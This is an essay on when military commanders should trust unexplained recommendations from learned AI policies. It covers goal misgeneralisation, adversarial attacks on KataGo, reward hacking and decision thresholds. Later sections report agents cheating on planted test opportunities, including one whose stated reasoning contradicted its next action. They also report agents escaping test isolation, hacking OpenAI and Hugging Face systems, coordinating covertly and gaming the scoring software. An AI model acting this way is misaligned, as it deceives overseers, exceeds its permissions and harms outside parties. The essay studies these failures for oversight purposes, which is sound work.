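| Staff's | 54 | 6 | 60 |

The system succeeds ten more times than the staff overall. But a commander would do best, with 72 successes, if she followed the system in the ordinary cases and the staff in the surprising ones. She would then be rejecting the system's surprising plans, which Simpson thinks are the most valuable.

A defender can correctly reply that the numbers are invented and could just as well favor acting on surprising moves. Such moves helped AlphaGo win at Go, and a player who vetoed them would have made it weaker. An army has to count the surprising cases separately to find out whether acting on them helps, and ten cases are too few to tell a 40% success rate from a 60% one. It could generate thousands more in the simulator, but whether those results apply to war depends on how closely the simulator resembles it.

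### From the board to the battlefield

Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, they count territory to decide the winner, and losing does no harm. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, played itself 4.9 million times. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games are "a microcosm of something important in real life" that people can practise many times in a setting that is both serious and not serious. Armies can't practise war this way. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the commercial successes of AI depend on plentiful data, repeated opportunities for training and stable institutions, and that war tends to undermine all three.

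Supporters of the policy can fairly argue that it is out of date to dismiss games as too simple. Andrulis and colleagues point out that Dota 2 hides information from players, requires teamwork and offers up to 170,000 possible actions at a time, yet OpenAI Five competed successfully against the world's best players. They conclude that we should expect superhuman results in real applications too, though these are never guaranteed. The racing drone Swift, trained in simulation, has already beaten human champions in physical races.

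These replies deal with complexity and hidden information, but not with the enemy. The Dota 2 policies trained in the same game they later played. Swift's simulator had to reproduce one small aircraft on a known track, and data from a little real flying corrected the simulator's errors. A simulator of a ground war has to include weapons the enemy keeps secret and tactics it hasn't thought of yet. Self-play trains a policy against an opponent that adapts, but only within the rules the programmers wrote.

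The computer scientist David Parnas raised this difficulty in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel on computing for President Reagan's planned missile defence. As *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts, he argued that the software would have to assume things about enemy weapons that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand. He was criticising hand-written programs, whereas developers of a learned policy can vary the enemy's weapons at random over millions of runs. This makes the policy less dependent on any one guess, but only for the variations they thought to include.

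Parnas also observed that military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Those programmers could read the code, but nobody can repair a learned policy by reading its weights, so its developers would have to retrain it.

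War also has no agreed final score. A plan that captures a town can also lengthen the war, so designers have to reward something easier to count, such as ground taken or vehicles destroyed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, warns planners against relying too heavily on such quantitative measures.

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) goes further, denying that the record could ever carry over to military command. It argues that commanders need abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most likely explanation from limited evidence, whereas machine learning is inductive and generalises from examples. On this view, more data or computing power would not make up the difference. The argument is too hasty. Fan Hui would presumably have said that AlphaGo lacked whatever good Go players have, but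 it still won. If a system's plans kept succeeding against real opponents, the type of logic that produced them would matter little. The stronger objection is that almost nobody has such results for military plans.

How much carries over therefore depends on the case. Engineers understand the physics of a missile intercept or a dogfight fairly well and can test parts of their simulators on a range. They have much less knowledge and test data for a brigade's attack, the kind of decision Simpson and Hill and Blair write about.

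### Whether anyone can know that it does better

A commander may take part in hundreds of exercises but few real attacks, and no two of those attacks will be alike. If a system's surprising plans succeed only half the time, there is still a one in eight chance that the first three used for real will all succeed, which would greatly impress the staff at headquarters.

Simpson expects commanders to train with a system many times before they use it, so they would know its record. He concedes that this reduces the need for trust without removing it, because a planning system is only as good as its predictions of the enemy, and "the enemy has a vote". When the enemy changes tactics, the old record becomes less relevant. An army can retrain the policy in response, but Andrulis and colleagues cite research in which apparently trivial changes, such as a different random starting point for training,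 led to drastically different results. A record therefore applies only to the trained network that produced it, even if the next network is trained by the same method. An army that retrains every month will always be using a policy with almost no record.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces should stop concentrating on the model's reliability and look at how well people and machines adapt together under uncertainty. If he is right, the record Simpson relies on is incomplete even when it is accurate, because it describes only the software, and the commander also needs to know about the headquarters that uses it.

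The best counterargument is that human judgement is also badly tested, so it would be unfair to require thousands of scored battles from the policy but not from officers. Generals also make few big decisions, and nobody reruns a campaign to see whether the other plan would have worked. An experienced officer who "just knows" that the marsh is wrong may be no more able to explain it than Fan Hui was.

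This reply works against anyone who treats the colonel's instinct as safe, but it doesn't establish a duty to comply. Simpson makes the duty depend on people knowing that the recommendation is better, and they don't know that when both the colonel and the policy are poorly tested. The colonel can also answer questions about the marsh, as Grant answered Sherman, and people can check some of his answers on the ground before morning. Simpson's conclusion is much stronger where people can know that the recommendation is better, as they might with a policy that isolates infected computers thousands of times a year under varied attacks.

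### What the adversary's choice changes

The competitive argument is older than Hill and Blair's article. Breaking Defense made it in its report on the Army War College conference, which Hill helped to organise. It warned that anyone who rejects an AI's plans because they are incomprehensible rules out strategies that "might work" and is therefore likely to lose to an opponent who trusts his AI. One participant asked when to give up on understanding and "hit the I-believe button".

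The fact that a rival's AI system might work doesn't show that a commander who refuses similar advice is likely to lose. Refusing is a disadvantage if the advice is good, but if it is bad, the rival will suffer for following it and the commander will have lost nothing. The rival's trust in its system isn't evidence either way. Hill and Blair quote Erik Lin-Greenberg, who says that militaries which "effectively integrate" AI will be better placed, but whether acting on unexplained advice is effective is the point in dispute. An opponent who knows that a headquarters follows its software without question can also try to exploit that, as people have done in beating superhuman Go programs by targeting their weaknesses.

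Even if the rival did gain a real advantage, that would put pressure on a military to act on unexplained moves but would not justify doing so. An enemy that gains an edge by ignoring the risk to civilians makes the war harder for its opponent, but does not give the opponent a right to ignore that risk too. Nor does the enemy's advantage give a commander the right to ignore the risk to soldiers sent into danger on an untested recommendation.

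Defenders have two replies. The first is that defeat also kills people, so a commander who cares about her soldiers has to count the lives that could be lost by refusing good advice. That is correct, and it means she can't assume that refusing is the cautious choice. The second is that questioning the AI takes time. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders slowed down because they stopped to interrogate the AI's logic. Such a delay could be fatal in a missile attack. War Room (2024), the Army War College's online journal, warns that human decisions in such fast systems may at best keep up "an illusion of human control". But a brigade staff has a night to decide. If a rival has a planning system, that is a reason for the staff to have tested its own against hostile human teams months earlier, when a surprising plan that failed would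 have lost them only an exercise.

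## How policies with excellent records fail

A success rate from exercises is an average over the situations that the exercises happened to include. Suppose a policy succeeds 99% of the time in situations like those it trained on and 30% of the time in others, and that familiar situations make up 98% of the tests. Its record is then

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.976

or nearly 98%. If only 60% of the situations in the field are familiar, the same policy succeeds about 71% of the time. If an enemy works out which situations are unfamiliar and creates them on purpose, the figure falls to 30%, although nobody has changed the software.

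Researchers have produced failures like these in experiments. They have also studied a failure that the arithmetic doesn't cover, in which a policy earns a high score without doing the job. To find such faults before it relies on a policy, an army can pay for explanations or for more tests, and the experiments give some idea of which would have worked.

### A missing enemy in Amidar

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use. Even a small shift can do harm. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which DARPA helped to fund, describes a network trained by Q-learning to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player collects points by moving along the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. The network played well and seemed to use clever tactics, such as hiding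 until the enemies had passed. When the researchers removed one enemy, which should have made the game easier, the network played significantly worse on average, and the more enemies they removed, the worse it got. They concluded that it had no robust strategy and was using the enemies as a signal for how to move.

All the enemies were always present in training, so a rule that depended on every one of them lost no points. When an enemy was missing, the network received an input unlike any in its training. It still carried out the usual multiplications and produced a score for each action, because such a network has no mechanism to stop it when an input is unfamiliar.

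A list of the features behind each move might have been falsely reassuring, because the enemies would probably have been near the top, and good human players watch the enemies too. An explanation would have exposed the fault only if it showed how the enemies' positions led to a move. More testing would have exposed it easily if someone had thought to remove an enemy, but a million more games on the standard board would only have added to the agent's good record.

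The paper proposes a warning signal for such cases, the distance from the current state to the nearest one in training:

d(s) = min ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖

Here s′ ranges over the stored training states, and φ(s) is the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer when the input is s. A large distance suggests that s is unlike the states the policy was trained on. But the network itself computes φ, so if it has learned to ignore some detail, such as the markings on a vehicle, a change in that detail will barely affect the distance. The researchers also measure how far the network's predicted return differs from the return the agent actually collects, but they can calculate this only once the game is over, which for a commander would mean after the battle.

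Military simulators differ from the field in many ways besides one missing enemy, and the world can also change after training. Probasco and colleagues recall that models which had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They warn that operators can't always see such a decline. A policy can also end up in unfamiliar situations through its own actions, unlike those models, which only made predictions. If a drone has a 1% chance at each step of straying outside the conditions it trained in, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of doing so within 100 steps.

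The size of the gap is hard to estimate for military policies because results that would show it, such as those from the X-62A's live dogfights, are secret.

### The wrong goal from the right reward

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may get stuck or crash. It may also keep acting competently but pursue the wrong goal, which is harder to notice. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

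The reward was correct, but in training, getting the coin and going right always earned the same points, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The drone at the depot could fail in the same way. If every simulated intruder comes up the gully, a policy that looks for intruders and a policy that only watches the gully earn the same return in training, but the second would miss an intruder who came by the river.

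Langosco and colleagues distinguish this fault, *goal misgeneralisation*, from ordinary incompetence by comparing two probabilities for the route τ that an agent takes in the new setting. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that route if the agent were pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent were following some arbitrary rule that maps inputs to actions. They diagnose goal misgeneralisation when the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ).

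They tried the definition on simulated routes across a grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each route's probability, so a lower number means a more probable route.

| Route taken after the change | Pursuing a goal | Arbitrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Mostly random wandering | 72 | 69 |
| Straight to the real goal | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The calculation identifies an agent that wanders. But an agent heading to the wrong place moves about as purposefully as one heading to the right place, and only its low reward distinguishes the two, which is a problem in the field, where there may be nobody measuring reward.

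An investigator who had examined the CoinRun agent's critic beforehand would have had good reason to be suspicious, but would have got the agent's goal wrong. Langosco and colleagues studied the critic's value estimates across 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. This correctly suggested that the agent was ignoring the coin, but wrongly suggested that it was heading for the wall. When the team made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials, leaving behind the positions that its critic rated highest. The team also mapped the pixels that most affected the critic's output. These maps highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the team could not rule out that the coin mattered as well.

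Testing the agent on a single batch of levels with the coin moved would have shown whether it was pursuing the coin. When the team placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

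In all these experiments, the researchers knew which two things to separate. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an attempt to do without that knowledge. An agent kept learning in the altered levels without receiving any reward there, and it learned to pursue the coin. This method requires access to the new conditions before the policy has to perform in them, which an army facing a new enemy may not have.

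### Opponents trained to beat one program

An enemy can seek out situations that are unfamiliar to a policy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such situations for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaGo's successors, KataGo learned by self-play, and it searches through possible continuations before each move.

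The team trained a second network to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The team allowed itself to feed any position into that network and read the output, but not to look at the weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

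Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by reaching positions where KataGo passed too early and ended the game behind on points. After the researchers added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So the team trained another attacker, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

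The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. But one member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

An explanation would have helped only if somebody had asked about the right position. KataGo reports its estimated chance of winning, but in the games it lost, this estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture. Once the team knew about the rings, it compared the network's activity on two boards that differed only by the stone that completed the ring. A few channels in the 26th layer responded very differently. These tools could locate the fault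 in the network once someone knew it existed, but before then nobody had a reason to compare those two boards.

Further ordinary testing would not have found KataGo's weakness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. They found it by training an attacker to beat KataGo, and armies could test their own policies the same way.

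Repairing the fault has been harder. KataGo's developer began to include ring positions in its training in December 2022, and the existing attacker soon stopped winning. After more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the repaired program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested more thorough defences and trained new attackers against each one.

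| Defence | What the new attacker did | Attacker's wins | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | Induced KataGo to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| The same with more positions, version of May 2024 | Used a bigger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence in turn | Used a ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
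| The same nine rounds, facing a separately trained attacker | Used a long ring with many stones open to capture | 81% | 512 |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | Used a ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

Each round of training worked against the attacks it covered. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games against earlier attackers, but attackers using slightly different rings still beat it. People find the differences subtle and can defend against all of these rings about equally well.

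The defences did make attacks require more computation. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might remove the vulnerability completely. The main obstacle is finding those attacks, which in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that might reduce that computation. It searches for situations in which a policy does badly, without needing to train an attacker, but it does not repair the faults it finds. KataGo's developer may have fixed the vulnerability since, but no published test seems to show this.

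How much of this applies to war is uncertain. The attackers played enormous numbers of games against an exact copy of the program, but an air force gets few chances to practise against a rival's policy, and an aircraft can't move however it likes. An enemy that captures a drone, however, can copy its policy and practise in a simulator, and it may not need an exact copy. The ring attacker won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs it had never played, and human players have used the trick against several more. Go should also have been easy to defend, as Tseng and colleagues point out, because the rules are fixed, each turn allows a limited number of moves, and the programs are far stronger than any human. Retraining a policy often would deny the enemy a fixed target, but each retrained policy would start without a record.

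### Reward hacking

The CoinRun agent scored badly as soon as the coin was moved, so anyone tracking its score could have noticed the failure. In *reward hacking*, the score stays high because the policy earns it without doing what the designers intended.

Suppose a policy defends a network on which two infected computers each set off ten alarms a day. The designers deduct one point for each alarm and five points for each machine the policy takes offline. Doing nothing loses 20 points a day. Isolating both infected computers loses 10, and shutting down the server that records the alarms loses only 5. The best-scoring policy therefore shuts down the server, which leaves the computers infected and the defenders unable to see the alarms. If someone asks why it did so, "to reduce the number of alarms" is a true answer, but it would be equally true of isolating the infected computers. An explanation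 reveals the fault only if it includes how the action reduces alarms.

Reinforcement learning has long had this problem. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2022 in which stronger optimisation could raise the score while worsening performance on the intended task. It also reports that Anthropic recently rolled back a training run after its agents learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

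Phan and colleagues tested how readily current agents, which are language models that work with software tools, take such shortcuts. Each test combines a difficult task, a setting where honest work is clearly expected, and a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent enters a contest to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and the image file's metadata points to another file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer doesn't count as cheating unless the agent then tries to open or use the coordinates file.

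Average rates for nine agents across ten task categories ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 47%. One category measures how far an agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion, so the averages aren't purely rates of cheating.

The agents of 2025 did this too, though less often. GPT-5 cheated in 95% of the photograph tasks but 5% of the protein design tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never cheated in either. On four matched tasks, both cheated less than newer agents from the same companies. They found fewer of the planted clues and acted less often on the ones they found. But more capable agents aren't necessarily worse. Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8% over the nine categories other than flattery, while its successor, Opus 5.5, averages about 11%.

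These agents can give reasons in plain language, so their behavior can show whether such reasons would have warned anyone. In one protein task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then located a colleague's submission. The summary of its reasoning included a statement that it shouldn't look at or copy the file, but it opened the file in its next action. A supervisor who read the reasoning but not the log of actions would have been reassured.

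More testing finds this behaviour, but a clean result has limited value. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted". The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 saw its rate rise from 41.6% to 96.6% when the researchers gave it its tools through a general-purpose package instead of Meta's own software. Explicitly telling models not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after being reminded to do its own work.

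Phan and colleagues defend calling an agent a cheat for opening a file that nobody had forbidden, on the grounds that people don't list every prohibited shortcut when they assign work. A commander who tells a planning agent to find the enemy's artillery doesn't expect to have to forbid it from altering the intelligence database to show artillery where it has already looked.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

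In July 2026, several models acting as agents did real damage while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had assigned.

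For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents using the board at about 1,200. Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole evaluation, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the results. Phan and colleagues note that OpenAI's own account lists reward gaming as a contributing factor.

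People could have learned a good deal about what the agents were doing by reading their messages, without any special method of explanation. OpenAI now plans to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, but the company wasn't relying on those safeguards in July. A policy like Swift's, which outputs only thrust and rates of turn, produces no messages to monitor.

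More testing probably would not have prevented the incident, because the agents were already in a test and earlier runs had shown signs of trouble. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour first emerged more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The outside investigation can't establish why, because OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

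## How much doubt should count

A policy recommends that a commander send her brigade through a marsh, and her staff want to use the road. She knows from programs like KataGo that an excellent record can hide a serious weakness. But every plan is uncertain, including the staff's, so she can't reject a plan just because she has doubts about it. She has to work out how likely the policy's plan is to be the better one, and how likely it would need to be before she should order it.

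### Four different doubts

She may doubt the facts on the ground. The map shows firm soil, but it has rained for a week. She would have the same doubt if a colonel had proposed the marsh, and scouts can often settle it. (Where the doubt is whether a person is a civilian, the law of armed conflict presumes that he is.)

A commander may doubt that the policy is working as it did in its tests. A faulty radio link may be sending it yesterday's positions, or the enemy may have done something that never came up in training. Scouts can't settle this doubt, but engineers might be able to by comparing the current inputs with those from the tests.

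The policy may also work exactly as it did in its tests, but its reward may not match what she wants. If the designers gave points for reaching the river quickly and none for keeping a supply route open, the route through the marsh may score highest and leave the brigade without fuel. More test runs won't reduce this doubt if the testers judge success by the same reward.

People question a policy more readily than they question the human judgment that disagrees with it. For example, staff may dislike a policy's route through a marsh because the route is bad, or only because they have always trained on roads.

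Small doubts add up. If the commander is 95% sure of the facts, 95% sure that the policy is working and 95% sure of its reward, and the plan needs all three to be right, she can be only 86% sure of the plan (0.95³, if the three are independent).

### Which record applies to a surprise

In an invented example, an army tests a planning system on 1,000 problems and finds that 30 of its recommendations are serious errors, so the system is 97% reliable. The staff write down what they would do before seeing each recommendation.

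| Recommendation | Number | Serious errors | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff would have chosen it anyway | 900 | 3 | 99.7% |
| Surprising to the staff | 100 | 27 | 73% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 97% |

The 97% figure comes mostly from cases where the staff didn't need the system. When the system makes a surprising recommendation without explaining it, the commander should start from 73% instead.

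The commander knows that the plan breaks the accepted principles, and recommendations that do so have their own track record. Simpson overlooks this when he leaves her with only the system's general reliability to go on.

*Reflection and Disagreement*, by the philosopher Elga (2006), defends the general principle that someone who disagrees with an adviser should go by how reliable they expected the adviser to be in such circumstances, not by the adviser's overall ability. Suppose you know that a friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you are 80% confident that if the two of you ever disagree on a hot day, she will be the one who is mistaken. If you then disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong, however good her judgment usually is.

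How much to trust the advice depends partly on how strange it is. Elga would believe his weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but not if she predicted a rain of eggplants. In another example, two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first can reasonably trust her own figure, because she would have expected any answer that looked insane to her to be wrong. But if each finds the other's answer insane, and each has been wrong about half the time in past disputes of this kind, neither has grounds for confidence. The commander should therefore check how well the system performed when the staff thought its plan absurd, as well as when they found it merely unusual.

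Narrower groups contain fewer cases, so their rates are less certain. Even with 100 surprises, the true rate could plausibly lie between 64% and 81%. If the staff found only nine of them absurd, a record of those nine would be almost useless.

Breast cancer screening shows the same split in real data, though with an image classifier instead of a learned policy. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists and a program independently examine the mammograms of 15,356 women. The program flagged 1,223 women, of whom 102 (8.3%) had cancer. Among the 362 whom a radiologist had also flagged, 92 (25%) had cancer, compared with 10 (1.2%) of the 861 flagged by the program alone. Those ten cancers were the whole benefit of adding the program, since the radiologists had missed them.

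To compile such a record, testers need to know how the plans turned out. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. If one of them assumed at every disagreement that she was probably right, she would become convinced, without evidence, that she was the better judge. A staff makes the same mistake if it logs every plan it disliked as a system error, as does a vendor that logs every override as a human error.

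### Whether to trust the objection

Bail hearings offer unusually good evidence on whether human overrides improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial and a judge decides. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that leniency alone could not make a judge look worse. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

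The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and money. The weaker judges tended to overreact to dramatic but uninformative events, such as the arrest of a different defendant for a violent crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, cautions that the sample contained only 62 judges.

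These percentages don't apply to a brigade staff, who face far fewer and less similar decisions. But they do show that an experienced person's override isn't necessarily an improvement. In a headquarters, as in court, an objection is probably worth more when the people making it have information that the software lacks.

Elga suggests how to treat information that an adviser lacks. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds. If you trust her judgment, you should believe what she would believe if she knew. Staff can sometimes run this test on a policy. If a farmer has told them that part of the marsh is flooded, they can add the flood to the policy's input and run it again. If it still chooses the marsh, their objection is weaker. If the policy has no input for flooding, they have a much better reason to overrule it.

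People can also be too reluctant to accept an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* reports a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing such advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two arrangements across ten datasets. In one, a person makes an initial choice, sees the AI's advice and then decides. People in this arrangement rejected 80% of wrong advice, but they seldom switched when the AI correctly disagreed with them. In the other, a person and the AI choose independently and a second person breaks any tie. The tiebreakers rejected only 47% of wrong AI choices, yet this arrangement was more accurate overall because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong.

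An army can't count on the same benefit with surprising plans. In the invented example, suppose a second officer approves all 73 good surprising plans and rejects 47% of the 27 bad ones. About 14 bad plans get through, so 84% of the plans she approves are good. Whether 84% is enough depends on how much damage a bad plan does.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the policy's action turns out better than the human plan. G is the gain if it does, and L is the loss if it turns out worse. Compared with the human plan, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

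p > L / (L + G)

Medicine has the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with G and H with L gives the same formula.

If the loss from a bad surprise equals the gain from a good one, acting is worthwhile whenever p is above 50%. If the loss L is ten times the gain G, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. Suppose that in the invented example every surprising recommendation that isn't a serious error would beat the staff's plan. Then p is 73%, and acting on all 100 surprises would gain 73 units and lose 270. A commander who took p to be 97% would still have acted, because 97% is above the threshold.

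Even 73% may be too high, because a plan can avoid serious error and still be a little worse than the staff's. The figure also comes from tests, so it doesn't account for an enemy who behaves differently from the one in the tests. If the testers scored plans by the system's own reward, it also leaves out any doubt about that reward.

The estimate of G should be doubted too, especially if it comes from the policy's own scores. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose three plans are equally good, and each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.85 points too high on average. With 1,000 such plans, the excess is about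 3.2 points. If the true G is half what the commander believes, L is twenty times G rather than ten, and the threshold is 95%.

### Checks, delays and small trials

The staff could test the marsh plan before she decides, for example by playing it out against officers acting as the enemy. Suppose the test passes 90% of good recommendations and 30% of bad ones. Of the 100 surprises, 65.7 good ones and 8.1 bad ones would pass on average. A recommendation that passes would therefore have an 89% chance of being good (65.7 / 73.8), still below 91%.

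Passing this check raises the figure from 73% to 89%, but the check alone doesn't help the commander, because she should refuse the plan whether it passes or fails. Passing a second check of the same quality would raise the figure to 96% if the two checks' errors are independent. Two teams with the same wrong map would probably pass the same bad plans, and agreement between several AI systems has the same limitation.

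Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. In the example, if the delay from checking loses a tenth of G, the thresholds are about 79% and 97%. At 73%, the commander should refuse without checking. If the loss from a bad plan were only five times the gain from a good one, the lower threshold would drop to 67% and she should run the check.

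A staff with one night must also choose what to check. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) points out that a person and an AI may disagree wildly about something that doesn't affect the outcome, so the point on which the staff and the policy disagree most isn't necessarily the best one to check. The staff could spend the whole night debating which company should lead when the attack depends on whether the marsh will bear a tank.

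Waiting is worthwhile if it may bring information that would change the decision while the commander can still act on it. If a drone will have photographed the marsh by midnight and the brigade moves at four, she loses nothing by waiting for the pictures. If the enemy is laying more mines every hour, she has to weigh the value of the pictures against the danger of the added mines. The captain of a ship with a missile twenty seconds away will learn nothing useful in time, so for him waiting has the same effect as refusing the system's recommendation.

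A small trial can make sense for a plan that she shouldn't order outright. Suppose she first sends a single company into the marsh, which puts a tenth of L at risk, and its progress shows for certain whether the plan is good. If G is 1 and L is 10, sending in the whole brigade has an expected value of 0.73 − 2.7, or about −2. The trial has an expected value of 0.73 − 0.27, or 0.46, minus whatever is lost through the delay. The trial doesn't make the plan more likely to be good, but it reduces the loss if the plan is bad.

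Real trials are less informative. Ground that supports one company may turn to mud under a brigade, and an enemy who sees the company may move, or let it through and wait for the rest. The trial is also a small risk only for the brigade, since a soldier who drowns in it loses as much as he would in the full attack.

Where people can undo an action, L shrinks and the threshold falls with it. If isolating a server for ten minutes does half as much harm as stopping a real intrusion does good, the threshold is 33%, and a policy that is right 73% of the time exceeds it without any check. Radiologists could use flags that were right 1.2% of the time for the same reason. A flag led only to a discussion among three specialists, who recalled some of the women for further examination. Lehnen and colleagues report 149 more recalls than the two radiologists' findings would have produced, and the ten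 extra cancers. The flags could not have justified sending all 861 women straight to surgery.

### When refusing is dangerous too, and when nobody knows p

The human plan can also end in disaster. In a second invented example, the brigade has to reach a besieged town, and the main enemy force is either on the road or beyond the marsh. The table gives the deaths to expect from each order.

| Order | Enemy on the road | Enemy beyond the marsh |
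|---|---|---|
| Marsh (the policy's plan) | 10 | 210 |
| Road (the staff's plan) | 200 | 50 |

Here G is 190 lives and L is 160, so the threshold is 46%. If there is a 73% chance that the enemy is on the road, taking the marsh would lead to 64 deaths on average, and taking the road would lead to about 160. Refusing the unexplained plan would be more dangerous, although the commander would probably find refusal easier to defend at an inquiry.

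Often nobody can give an exact estimate such as 73%. The developers may have retrained the policy last week, or the enemy may have a weapon that no test included. But the commander may not need an exact value. If every plausible estimate lies between 64% and 81%, she should refuse when the threshold is 91% and act when it is 46%. The range fails to settle the decision only when the threshold falls inside it.

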